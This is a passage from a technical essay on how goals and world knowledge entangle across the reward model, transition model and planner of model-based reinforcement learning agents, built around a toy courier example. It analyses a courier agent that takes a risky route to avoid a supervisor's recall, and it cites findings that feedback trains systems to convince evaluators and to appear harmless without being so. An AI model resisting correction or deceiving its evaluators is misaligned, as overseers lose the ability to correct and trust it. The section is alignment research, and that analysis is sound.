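The shaped rewards in the table depend on where each step leads. Suppose the courier's reward model scores actions instead, giving 0 for choosing the bridge, −1 for choosing the road, and 0 for the last step from M. In training, these scores produce the right choice every time.

Then the flood weakens the bridge so that it holds half the time, and engineers fully correct the courier's transition model. The planner now predicts that half of all crossings end in the river. The courier still takes the bridge, because the reward model gives 0 for choosing the bridge, whether or not it holds, and −1 for choosing the road. This earns its designers 5 on average, instead of the 9 they would get if it took the road.

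Under the simple mapping, this is an alignment failure, because the transition model is correct and the error is in the reward model. But the designers' wishes haven't changed, and the reward model fit them perfectly before the flood. The error is an outdated assumption that the bridge holds. Correcting the transition model doesn't fix this, because the assumption is built into the difference between the rewards of 0 and −1.

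The error comes from scoring actions, not from shaping itself, because each action's score is correct only if the action still leads where it used to lead. If the reward model had scored steps by their destination, falling in the river would have received 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The bridge would average −5 and the road −1, so the courier would switch to the road. The road's margin of 4 over the bridge would equal the true margin, 9 − 5.

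Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that learning algorithms can produce this kind of reward on their own. The courier's 0 and −1 are called advantages in reinforcement learning. An advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the state, here 10 − 10 and 9 − 10. They studied a method that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour, and showed that in its unrestricted form it converges on the expert's advantages, a result they call "heavily entangled" with the dynamics of the training environment. To fix this, they split the learned function into a reward that depends only on the current state and a separate shaping term. The shaping term can absorb the optimal value function, which leaves the true reward in the state-only part.

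They tested both versions after changing the environment:

- In randomly generated environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward and gave optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. The version that scored actions did barely better than moving at random.
- In a small maze, they moved the gap in a wall from one side to the other. Only the state-only reward reliably led the agent to the goal. Rewards that scored actions encouraged it to take its old path, which was now blocked.
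- They disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". With the state-only reward it learned to crawl on its hind legs and scored about 130, compared with about 316 when it trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the expert scored −59.

The ant's result shows that separating the reward from the dynamics helps a great deal but does not recover everything. Fu and colleagues' theoretical guarantee also assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, so it would not cover a designer who cares how the courier travels. Another remedy is to vary the dynamics during training. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that expert demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

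A reward can also remain useful after the dynamics change, even without such precautions. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025), a reward learned for landing a simulated spacecraft still produced mostly successful landings after the researchers added random wind. An outdated fact in a reward model does harm only when it is wrong enough to change which action looks best. Moving the gap in a wall can do this because it reverses the correct direction, whereas wind disturbs the result of each action.

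People who supply feedback can also introduce factual beliefs into a reward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) consider someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. This person may prefer the taste, or may dislike vegetables but believe they are healthy. A reward model that treats the choice as a matter of taste will encode the belief about health as a preference.

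Marklund and colleagues analyse a standard method for learning a reward model, in which people compare short clips of behaviour and the algorithm assumes they judge each clip only by the rewards visible in it. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, and each clip shows a single step, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The reward module, which was supposed to hold only the objective, then contains the same mixture as a critic. Longer clips produce a blend of reward and value.

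For the courier, this error is worse than a stale fact. A person who compares a step to M with a step to N knows that the south gate is just beyond M, and may judge the two about equally good. The reward model then gives 10 for reaching M as well. If the courier can turn back from M to J, it can shuttle between them and collect 10 on every second step, even if returning to J pays nothing. With discounting, shuttling is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 53, while going on to the gate is worth only 10 + 9 = 19, so the courier never delivers the parcel. Proper shaping prevents this because it subtracts Φ when the courier leaves M.

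Marklund and colleagues prove that even a very slight blend can lead to the worst possible outcome by the true reward. In their example, the agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate state to reach a goal with a large reward, and can return to the goal only rarely. Even a small learned reward for the intermediate state makes staying there forever optimal under the learned reward function. The theorem covers only that example, but they expect the same effect wherever good states are hard to revisit and useful but unrewarding ones are easy to occupy. They also cite earlier experiments with Atari games, in which learned rewards tended to be heavily shaped.

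### When the states change their meaning

So far we have assumed that the states given to the courier's reward model have fixed meanings. In PlaNet, the reward model's input is the string of numbers that the encoder and the transition model use as their state, and further training can change what those numbers mean. If the code that used to stand for the north gate comes to stand for the waypoint, an unchanged reward model will give 10 for reaching the waypoint, even though the training may have made the world model more accurate.

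*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described the philosophical version of this problem before PlaNet. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. The agent faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one. In de Blanc's example, an agent thinks in terms of classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms as it used to understand them.

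De Blanc proposes that the agent translate its goal by finding a mapping from new states to old ones and giving each new state the utility of the old states it maps to. A good mapping lets each model reproduce the other's predictions about the effects of actions and what the agent will see. In a test, an agent's goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believed the corridor had four cells, then learned that there were five. The best mapping from ten runs of a simple search matched the ends in the new model with the ends in the old one and split the new middle cell about evenly between the two old middle cells, so the agent's goal remained the right-hand end.

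The corridor is an easy case because its end looks different from the other cells. If the goal had been the second cell from the left, the same mapping would have given full utility to the new second cell and about half to the middle one. It isn't obvious that the designer meant this. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it requires too much computation for large models.

An agent in de Blanc's crisis at least has access to its own old model. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a harder problem. People's values depend on things in their own model of the world, such as trees, cars or other people's happiness. These are latent variables, meaning that people infer them rather than observe them directly. Some may not correspond to anything real, such as the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the human model also adopts its mistakes, but a better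 model may contain nothing for human values to refer to.

This undermines the calculation of specification error, which subtracts the intended reward from the signal and so needs an intended reward for each of the agent's states. The courier's states are places, but its designers want a satisfied customer. Entering the south gate counts as success on some days and not on others, so the designers have no single intended reward for G.

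A reward model can also be given states that correspond to nothing in the world because of errors in the transition model. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, demonstrates this with Shooter, a simple video game in which a ship fires at targets. The reward is -1 for each shot, 10 for a hit and 20 for a bullseye, and the shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit occurred. Talvitie gave the agent a transition model that predicts each pixel from a small area around it. The area was too small to predict explosions correctly, so the simulations contained malformed explosions that never occur in the game.

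A perfectly accurate reward function recognizes explosions only as they appear in the real game. The simulated explosions are malformed, so the function predicts no reward for a hit, and the planner doesn't favor shots that would hit. The agent failed with this function even when Talvitie had trained the transition model to keep its simulations stable. It also did poorly with a reward model trained on real screens. Talvitie then ran the simulation and the game side by side with the same actions, and trained the reward model to predict the game's rewards from the simulated screens. With this reward model, the agent performed about as well as one with a perfect transition model, although its simulated explosions were as malformed as before.

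The perfect reward function failed because it did not suit the transition model, and grading each module separately would not have revealed this. Talvitie describes learning the reward and learning the dynamics as "inherently entangled" whenever the dynamics model is flawed. Talvitie's error bound even allows for a model whose dynamics are unrelated to the environment's, as long as it predicts the right sequence of rewards.

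Improvements in the world model can also help alignment, if the objective refers to concepts in that model. Suppose the courier's reward model gives 10 whenever the customer receives the parcel, and the courier's world model learns to predict where the customer will be. The objective then generalizes to every gate that the customer might use, with no further training of the reward model. The 2022 essay *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* makes the stronger claim that an agent that already had a suitable goal would protect it as its capabilities grew, and would work out what the goal means in each new ontology. The essay offers less hope for shallow properties, such as "truthfulness" from naive training.

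This reply is right about an agent whose objective already contains the correct concept, but it doesn't explain how the concept gets there. A better world model can represent both "the customer has the parcel" and "the courier is behind a gate", and both fit the payments from a training period in which the customer was always there. Improving the world model therefore makes a good objective available but doesn't select it. Preserving the goal doesn't help if it is the wrong one, since the agent will protect and translate it anyway. The essay lists finding a suitable goal, instilling it and translating it as unsolved problems.

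### Alignment outside the reward model

Even if the courier's reward model matched the intended deliveries in every state, the courier might not be aligned. Soares counts submitting to shutdown as part of alignment, and many people would add honesty. Neither is straightforwardly a property of how a reward model scores outcomes.

Honesty is a relation between what an agent reports and what it believes. If the courier reports a delivery that it knows failed, a reward model that scores only the courier's location can't penalize the lie. It would need both the report and the courier's own estimate of what happened, but human raters usually see only the report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were correct, without making them correct more often. Human feedback rewards a model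 for appearing harmless and ethical, as Ngo and colleagues observe, and a reward model can accurately learn to score that appearance.

Accepting correction conflicts with a fixed reward more directly. In the weakened-bridge example, the crossing is worth 5 and the road 9. Suppose a supervisor at M now calls the courier back on half of its trips. A recall ends the trip with no reward, so the value of the road falls to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the courier risks the bridge to avoid the supervisor. It does this even though its reward model is correct about deliveries and its transition model is correct about the bridge and the supervisor. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that control mechanisms cut off high-scoring courses of action, so strong optimization favours resisting them.

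The designers could try to fix this in the reward model by giving a reward of 10 for a recall. The road would again be worth 9, and the courier would have no reason to avoid the supervisor. But 10 is the right amount only because it equals the value of carrying on from M. If the last stretch of the road starts to fail half the time, carrying on is worth 5, and the courier will prefer a recall to making its delivery. A reward for accepting correction therefore has to encode facts about the road, and it can go out of date like the reward of −1.

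Another approach is to leave the objective open. In the comments on *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn*, one commenter contrasts an agent whose goal is a self-contained part of it with a corrigible agent, which accepts correction and looks to its environment for the data that define its goal. For a courier of this kind, the important question is how it responds when its designers change the table of payments, and we can't learn that from the table's current contents.

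Some of an agent's good conduct may also come from rules that act on its choices directly. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the norms of AI agents, such as not lying and not running red lights, as specifications that developers implement as constraints. In a planner, such a rule can filter out forbidden plans before the reward model scores them. A designer could instead write the rule into the reward model as a penalty, but a rule applied only as a filter doesn't appear there. An engineer who inspected only the reward model might then mistake a safe courier for a reckless one.

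Agents without a planner can have the same kind of hidden disposition. Ngo and colleagues point out that a single network with no separate reward model could represent outcomes and goals implicitly in its weights.

However, a filter on plans depends on the transition model. A rule against using the bridge when it is unsafe can remove the plan to cross only if that model predicts that the bridge may give way.

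## Transition models and the traces of the training goal in them

Every learned transition model leaves something out, and what it leaves out depends on how it was trained. A model that learns from rewards can ignore whatever made no difference to them, and some of that may matter for a different goal. The simple mapping instead assumes that a transition model contains only knowledge, in which case an agent could keep the model when its goal changes, as PlaNet's designers hoped.

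### Models that only have to predict values

A planner uses a transition model to compare plans, so an error that never changes the value of a plan does no harm. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn this observation into a definition. They use "model" for a pair, a reward function r and a set of transition probabilities. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to every state. The model can then calculate:

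T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γv(s′) ]

The average is over the actions that π might choose in s and the next states s′ that the model predicts. This is one step of the Bellman equation, with v in place of the value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same result for every policy and function in those sets.

The choice of policies and functions determines how much of the world the model has to get right. If the agent already knows the rewards and the policies together try every action in every state, each function v gives one equation about the next-state probabilities for each state and action. One equation leaves many possible probabilities, but Grimm and colleagues prove that with as many independent functions as states, the model must match the real environment exactly.

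They see the slack as an advantage. A small model can't predict everything, and if it learns by matching observed transitions, it uses capacity on details that don't affect planning. In their experiments on a four-room maze, a catching game and a pole-balancing task, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same size trained to predict the next state, especially when the models were very restricted.

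*Proper Value Equivalence*, the follow-up by Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), loosens the requirement. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives the correct value function for each policy in a chosen set. Many models can meet this condition even when the set contains every policy, and planning with any of those models produces a policy that is optimal in the real environment. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, never affects the value of any policy, the model can predict anything about it.

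This guarantee applies only to the reward function that defined the values. Another reward function may depend entirely on a background that is irrelevant to the first, so a model that is flawless for the training goal can be useless for a different goal.

### One gate instead of two

The courier's original payments make it easy to build such a model. Entering either gate pays 10 and ends the trip, so no policy's value depends on which gate the courier enters. Suppose the model's encoder maps both gates to a single state, "gate". The merged model predicts that the bridge leads from J to the gate, and that the road leads from J to M and then to the gate. It gives the bridge a value of 10 and the road a value of 9. These values are correct, as are its values for every other policy, so the model is properly value equivalent with respect to all policies.

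The merged model can also adapt to the flood. Once it has learned that half of all crossings fail, it assigns the bridge a value of 5 and chooses the road.

The desk change, which cuts the payment at N to 5, is another matter. The designers want to give the courier the correct new objective, but its reward model has room for only one number, x, for entering the gate. The two routes are then worth:

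- bridge: x
- road: 0.9x

The courier takes the road only if 0.9x is greater than x, which no positive number satisfies. If x is 5, the courier values the bridge correctly but undervalues the road at 4.5. If x is 10, it values the road correctly at 9 but overvalues the bridge at 10. Either way it takes the bridge and earns 5. If x were negative, it would take the road, but only because the road postpones a penalty, and a courier free to wait at J would never leave.

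One way to avoid this problem is to let the reward depend on the state that the agent is leaving, as Grimm and colleagues allow. The reward model could then give 5 for reaching the gate from J and 10 for reaching it from M. The values would be correct, but the reward model would contain a fact about the map, namely that the bridge leads to the north gate. If someone then built a path from M to the north gate, the courier would expect 10 there and receive 5.

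The merged courier looks misaligned because it travels competently to a gate that its designers no longer value as much. Under the simple mapping, they should fix its reward model, but they can't express their preference there until the encoder and the transition model distinguish the two gates. The obstacle to the right objective is therefore in the modules that the mapping associates with capabilities.

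### What MuZero's model learns

Some of the best-known model-based agents learn in a way that permits this kind of merging. MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, has three learned functions. The first turns the board or screen into a string of numbers that serves as the state. The second takes a state and an action and outputs the next state and the reward, so it serves as both transition model and reward model. The third predicts a value and a policy from each state. Training adjusts all three together to improve the predictions of rewards, values and policies, without checking whether a predicted state matches the next board or screen.

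Grimm and colleagues show that a simplified version of this training loss puts an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence, but that doesn't make MuZero's model value equivalent in practice. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) also points out that, for algorithms like MuZero, it remains an open question whether the training signal determines a unique model.

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, examined the models that this training produces. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total discounted reward that the model predicted for sequences of actions with the total that the environment gave.

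The first test used each agent's own behaviour, which had produced the model's training data. Predictions were almost perfect over short horizons, but the errors grew as the horizon lengthened towards its maximum of ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy on which they should have been most accurate.

Next, the researchers ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to take it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences in all three environments and throughout training. Models from early in training also made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a model doesn't predict that a better policy is better, searching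 more deeply with that model won't help the agent find the policy.

The last experiment tested whether the model could support a search for good actions from scratch. MuZero's search normally follows a policy prior, a learned guess at good actions. He and colleagues replaced it with a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising, and replaced the learned value estimates with random simulations in the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. The Breakout result is weaker evidence against the model, because removing the prior there did not hurt search with the learned model more than search with the true dynamics.

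The training goal can influence MuZero's model through the loss and through the data. The loss trains the model only to predict rewards, values and policies. The data come from an agent already pursuing the training reward, so they consist mostly of actions that serve it. For example, a courier that nearly always takes the bridge sees little of the road. If new payments make the road the better route, the courier's model will be least reliable on the route it now needs to take. A change of goal can therefore make a transition model perform worse even though the world has not changed, and an experimenter testing the sharp-left-turn thesis could mistake this for a failure of capabilities to generalize.

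The experiments don't show how much each of these contributes, because He et al. never changed the reward and had no comparison model that learned from the same data by predicting images. They warn that their conclusions don't carry over directly to other methods, especially those that add losses to MuZero's. They suggest that predicting observations might help a model generalize from little data, because it provides a richer signal. But the model would still have no observations of a road the agent never took.

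### How much a model learns from one reward

The merged courier raises the more general question of how much of the world a model has to represent to predict a particular reward. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, measured this in an artificial environment. Its images depended on four hidden quantities and on a distractor that dominated the images. The model learned to reconstruct the images and predict a target at the same time. Vakalis then tried to read the four quantities off the model's internal state with a linear formula.

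The formula explained only about 10% of the variation in the four quantities when the target was a single weighted sum of them, and 76.5% when the target was all four. As Vakalis increased the number of independent targets from one to four, the number of quantities the formula could recover rose in step, also from one to four. Giving a single target more weight in training never allowed the formula to recover a second quantity.

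The courier's original payments are a target of the first kind. They equal 10 times the sum of two quantities, "at the north gate" and "at the south gate", each 1 if true and 0 if not. To predict these payments, a model needs to represent only the sum, as the merged state does. To also predict a second set of payments that treated the gates differently, it would have to tell the gates apart.

Training on several tasks should therefore produce a less specialized model, and some evidence supports this. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) reports that the states its model learned helped with a simulated robot task, "coffee-push", although neither the object nor the skill had appeared in training.

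A narrow reward does less damage when another training signal already supplies the missing information. In a second environment, where every frame clearly showed the four quantities, Vakalis's model learned all of them from reconstructing images, and adding a reward did not change what it represented. But reconstruction is only a partial safeguard, as the first environment shows, because it favours what takes up most of the picture. If the two gates differed only in a small sign above the door, a courier trained to reconstruct images might still fail to distinguish them. Vakalis's results come from small, controlled environments with linear targets. A more complicated reward, though still a single number, can depend on several quantities at once.

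### When the goal changes and the world does not

The Dreamer agents, which descend from PlaNet, learn to reconstruct images and predict rewards. Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) say in *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* that the learned states in such agents depend partly on the training rewards, whereas MuZero's depend on them fully. They tested how well one of these agents, DreamerV3, could adapt to a new goal in an unchanged world. In four of their five environments, the agent had to reach a particular one of four rooms. In the fifth, a version of the puzzle game Sokoban, it had to push boxes onto targets. The new goal was always on the opposite side of the map.

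The researchers relabelled the agent's stored experience with the new rewards, then trained a new reward predictor and a new policy. DreamerV3 failed to adapt in any of the five environments when they kept the world model fixed, and adapted only in the smallest maze when they let the world model change too.

Their own design adds a step between the learned state and the reward. The model first predicts a few named facts, such as the agent's coordinates or the positions of the boxes, and calculates the reward from these facts alone. An engineer can then write a new reward using the same facts. When the training data included labels for the facts, these agents adapted almost immediately in every environment. They could also plan for new goals without further learning, and succeeded in 75.6% of tests, compared with 79.3% for a planner with a perfect simulator.

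This would solve the merged courier's problem if the named facts included which gate the courier had reached. Tamassia and colleagues acknowledge that it would not help with a goal that depended on something the designers had not thought to name.

DreamerV3 probably failed partly because it had difficulty learning the new reward, not only because of what its transition model had learned about the maze. In two of the five environments, it had not reliably learned the original task either. A version of the new design that received no labels and relied on the same relabelled experience adapted in four of the five.

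### Learning the world before the task

Engineers can reduce a reward's influence by training the transition model before they give the agent any reward. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes the leading example, Dreamer 4, which was built to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Finding one takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 was trained in three stages, entirely on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, and found a diamond in 0.7% of its hour-long test episodes. No earlier agent had done this from recordings alone.

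1. One network learns to compress video frames. A second network, the transition model, learns to predict the compressed frames from the preceding frames and the player's actions. There are no rewards at this stage.
2. The researchers add an input that specifies one of 20 tasks, and train the second network to output actions and rewards for that task. The network also continues to learn video prediction.
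3. The agent practises inside its own world model and uses the learned rewards to improve. Only the policy and a new value function change, while the network that predicts the world stays fixed.

Two precautions in the second stage show how easily a task can influence predictions. The first is to give the task input to the parts of the network that predict actions and rewards, but not to the part that predicts the world. Otherwise the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find one. With this restriction, the task can affect the predicted future only through the agent's actions.

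Half of the clips in this stage are a random sample, and the other half show a player accomplishing one of the tasks. As a second precaution, the transition model learns only from the random half, to avoid what Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations".

Suppose that after the flood the courier's engineers train its transition model only on trips that ended in a delivery. In those records the bridge never gives way, so the model wrongly predicts that it always holds. The courier then values the bridge at 10 instead of 5 and prefers it to the road. The goal entered the model through the engineers' choice of which trips to keep, even though they never showed the model a reward and every trip in the record really happened.

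There is good evidence that Dreamer 4's world model can serve goals other than getting diamonds. A person who played inside the model, with its predictions in place of the real game, could complete 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. In another test, the researchers gave the model recordings from all three of Minecraft's dimensions, but included the players' actions only for the Overworld, where the game begins. The model still predicted the effects of actions in the other two dimensions. It achieved 76% or 80% of the improvement that complete action data would have brought, depending on the measure.

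Still, the separation between world and task is incomplete. In the second stage, the same network learns to predict video, actions and rewards, so learning the tasks can alter the weights it uses to predict the world. Freezing the network in the third stage prevents further changes but doesn't undo the earlier ones.

The recordings aren't neutral either, since they show what human players chose to do. A model trained without any videos of the Nether, one of the other two dimensions, predicted it poorly. The model also has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. These flaws would probably interfere more with a goal that involves tracking supplies than with one that involves building a wall. A transition model can therefore be free of the training reward and still suit some goals better than others.

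### Preferences that train a transition model

If each kind of feedback trained only its own module, with observations training the transition model and human preferences training the reward model, an engineer could keep an agent's knowledge free of goals by never training the transition model on preferences. The engineer could also assume that whatever the agent learned from preferences belongs to its objective.

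Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, break this pattern by training a transition model on preferences. When a reward model learns from people's comparisons of clips, the difference between two clips' learned rewards determines the predicted probability that a person prefers one to the other. RENEW keeps the formula but replaces each clip's reward with ℓ, the logarithm of the probability that the transition model gives to that clip:

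P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

Training on these comparisons raises the probability that the transition model assigns to the preferred clips. This improves the model's knowledge only if people prefer the more realistic clip. In an example from the paper, two simulated routes reach the same goal in a maze, one in seven steps and the other in three because it passes through a wall. A person judging which route does the task better may choose the shortcut, but would reject it when judging which is more realistic.

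The method works, but its simplest version needed about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW uses comparisons more efficiently by selecting transitions where the model's predictions are most uncertain. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number of untargeted comparisons raised it to 93.2%. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested only small environments, and a program with access to the true dynamics generated the preferences, so how well the method works with human raters is still unknown.

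Human raters might well choose the clip they would rather see instead of the more realistic one. Suppose they compare a clip in which the weakened bridge holds with one in which it gives way. The model's probabilities for these two outcomes add up to 1, so the formula simplifies to the probability that the model gives to the bridge holding. If the raters judge realism and choose each clip half the time, the model learns the correct probability of 0.5, and the courier values the bridge at 5. But if they choose by preference and pick the successful crossing 95% of the time, the model learns a probability of 0.95. The courier then values the bridge at 9.5 and prefers it to the road, which is worth 9. The raters' preferences have made the transition model inaccurate about the bridge, while the reward model still correctly gives 10 for a delivery.

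## Planning skill that lies outside the transition model

A courier with flawless models and a planner that looks only one step ahead had no reason to set out once the bridge was gone. If the flood only weakens the bridge, so that it holds half the time, the same courier sets out on the wrong route. Without a value function to estimate what comes later, it calculates:

- bridge: 0.5 × 10 = 5
- road: 0, because reaching M pays nothing

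The courier takes the bridge and gets 4 less than the 9 it would have got from the road. No correction to either model would help. A planner that looks two steps ahead finds the 9 and takes the road. Looking one step ahead would also be enough if the planner added the discounted value of M at the end, so a good value function can make up for a short horizon.

Learning agents show the same gap between knowing and planning. In *The LoCA Regret*, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) trained agents on a grid with an exit at each end, one with a reward of 4 and the other with a reward of 2. They then cut the better exit's reward to 1 and let the agents experience only the area around it. They next started the agents near the middle and measured how much more training the agents needed to head for the other exit. An agent that used its learned model to recalculate the value of every state needed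 no more training, even when it had learned the model ten times more slowly. Another agent learned its model in the same way but updated only the value of the state it was in, and its loss was equivalent to about 1,720 training steps of complete failure.

Weak planning can be worse than no planning. In a later version of the test, from *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022), an agent with this kind of limited planner mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free agent kept going to the devalued exit and collected a reward of 1.

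### How MuZero chooses a move

PlaNet's planner starts every search from the same broad bell curve. MuZero's planner, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, relies much more on what the agent has learned. It builds a branching record of the futures it has tried, using 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) set out the procedure in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*:

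1. **Encoding.** The agent encodes the current board or screen as the starting state, once per move.
2. **Selection.** Each simulation begins at the starting state and repeatedly takes the action a with the highest score, Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)). Q(a) is the average return found so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P(a) is the probability that the policy prior gives to the action, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the total for all actions in that state. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly.
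3. **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics function predicts the next state and the reward.
4. **Evaluation.** At this new state, called a leaf, the prediction function supplies a policy prior and a value, which stands in for all later rewards.
5. **Backup.** The search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted leaf value, and updates Q and n for every action on the path.
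6. **Action.** After the last simulation, the agent picks an action according to the visit counts n, favouring the ones that the search tried most.

The search takes the agent's knowledge from the predicted states and its objective from the predicted rewards. The leaf value depends on both and, like any value function, on an assumption about later behaviour. The policy prior is more like a habit, because it is trained to match the visit counts of earlier searches and so records which actions looked good under the rewards and dynamics used then. Only the rules for selecting actions, averaging values and counting visits contain nothing the agent has learned.

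More simulations weaken the habit. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that the visit counts approximate the policy y that maximizes

q · y − λ KL(P, y)

where q lists the values that the search has found and KL measures how far y departs from the prior P. The weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so a search with four times as many simulations gives the prior about half the weight.

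When the search runs few simulations, the prior can determine which actions it tries. Suppose the bridge's good record has given the courier a prior of 95% for the bridge and 5% for the road. After the flood, the search tries the bridge first and finds a value of 5, which rescaling turns into 1, while the untried road counts as 0. With MuZero's constants, the road's score first exceeds the bridge's after about 290 simulations. If the courier runs 800 simulations, the rest of them go to the road, and it will usually take that route. With only 50, it never considers the road, even though its models are correct.

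The leaf values can also preserve an old goal. Suppose only the north gate paid during training and couriers could not turn back from M, so the stored value of M is 0. The designers then set the payments to 5 at the north gate and 10 at the south gate and correct the reward model. The search again reaches M after about 290 simulations, but it stops there, uses the old value of 0, and gives the road an average of 0. The selection formula would not return the search to the road until about the 1,000th simulation, when it would go past M and find the payment at the gate. With 800 simulations, the courier takes the bridge and loses 4.

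MuZero failed to adapt when van Seijen and colleagues changed a reward in a simple driving task. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to its value function, which learns only from the states that the agent visits. PlaNet and DreamerV2 also adapted poorly in their tests, but a value function can't explain PlaNet's failure because PlaNet doesn't have one. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) attributes that failure to the stored experience from which the reward model learns. Both agents adapted and came close to optimal performance when they discarded old experience only from the area that had changed.

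### What planning contributed to MuZero

A trained agent may not need to search much if its policy prior records the results of earlier searches. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues measured how much each use of search contributed to MuZero's performance. They trained variants of the agent on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, Sokoban and Go on a small board. They scored the variants on a scale where 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of the full agent.

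| What the agent used full tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (one-step lookahead in training only) | 46.7% |
| Calculating what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. An agent that trained with search but acted from its policy prior alone kept about 90% of the full score. Search in the final test helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed pendulum). Searches two steps deep were enough to train a reasonable policy even in Sokoban and Go.

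These proportions do not hold everywhere. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero also played Atari games well without search, but in Go its play kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, a hundred times as long as in training. In later experiments by He and colleagues, planning did substantially better than the policy prior throughout training in all three environments, although they caution that the value function may account for part of the improvement.

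Hamrick and colleagues also switched trained agents to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior. Performance dropped catastrophically, even when they replaced the learned model with a perfect simulator, leaving the value function as the only learned component in use. They suggest that the value estimates were worst for actions the agent rarely took, which the policy prior had kept out of the search. An agent with a perfect transition model can therefore perform worse when its search becomes more thorough. MuZero's learned transition model is also less accurate away from the agent's own policy, so the prior limits the effect of its errors too.

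To test generalization, Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, and then put them in mazes of a different kind. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly as search increased to 125 simulations, then fell sharply. A perfect simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes. The researchers conclude that planning alone does not produce strong zero-shot generalization, meaning success in new situations without further training. When search relies on a prior and a value function, their failures to generalize also affect its results.

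### New levels and new rewards

The Minipacman mazes changed the layout but not the objective. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) tested both kinds of change. For new layouts, it used Procgen, a set of 16 video games that generate their own levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played unseen ones. For new objectives, it used Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. The agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted others with different reward functions.

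The researchers compared MuZero with a model-free Q-learning agent built to be as similar to it as possible, and with a version of MuZero that also learned to reconstruct images. Procgen scores run from 0 to 1, and Meta-World results are success rates.

| Test | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, new levels | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Meta-World, 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
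| New tasks after those 10 | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| Meta-World, 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks after those 45 | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

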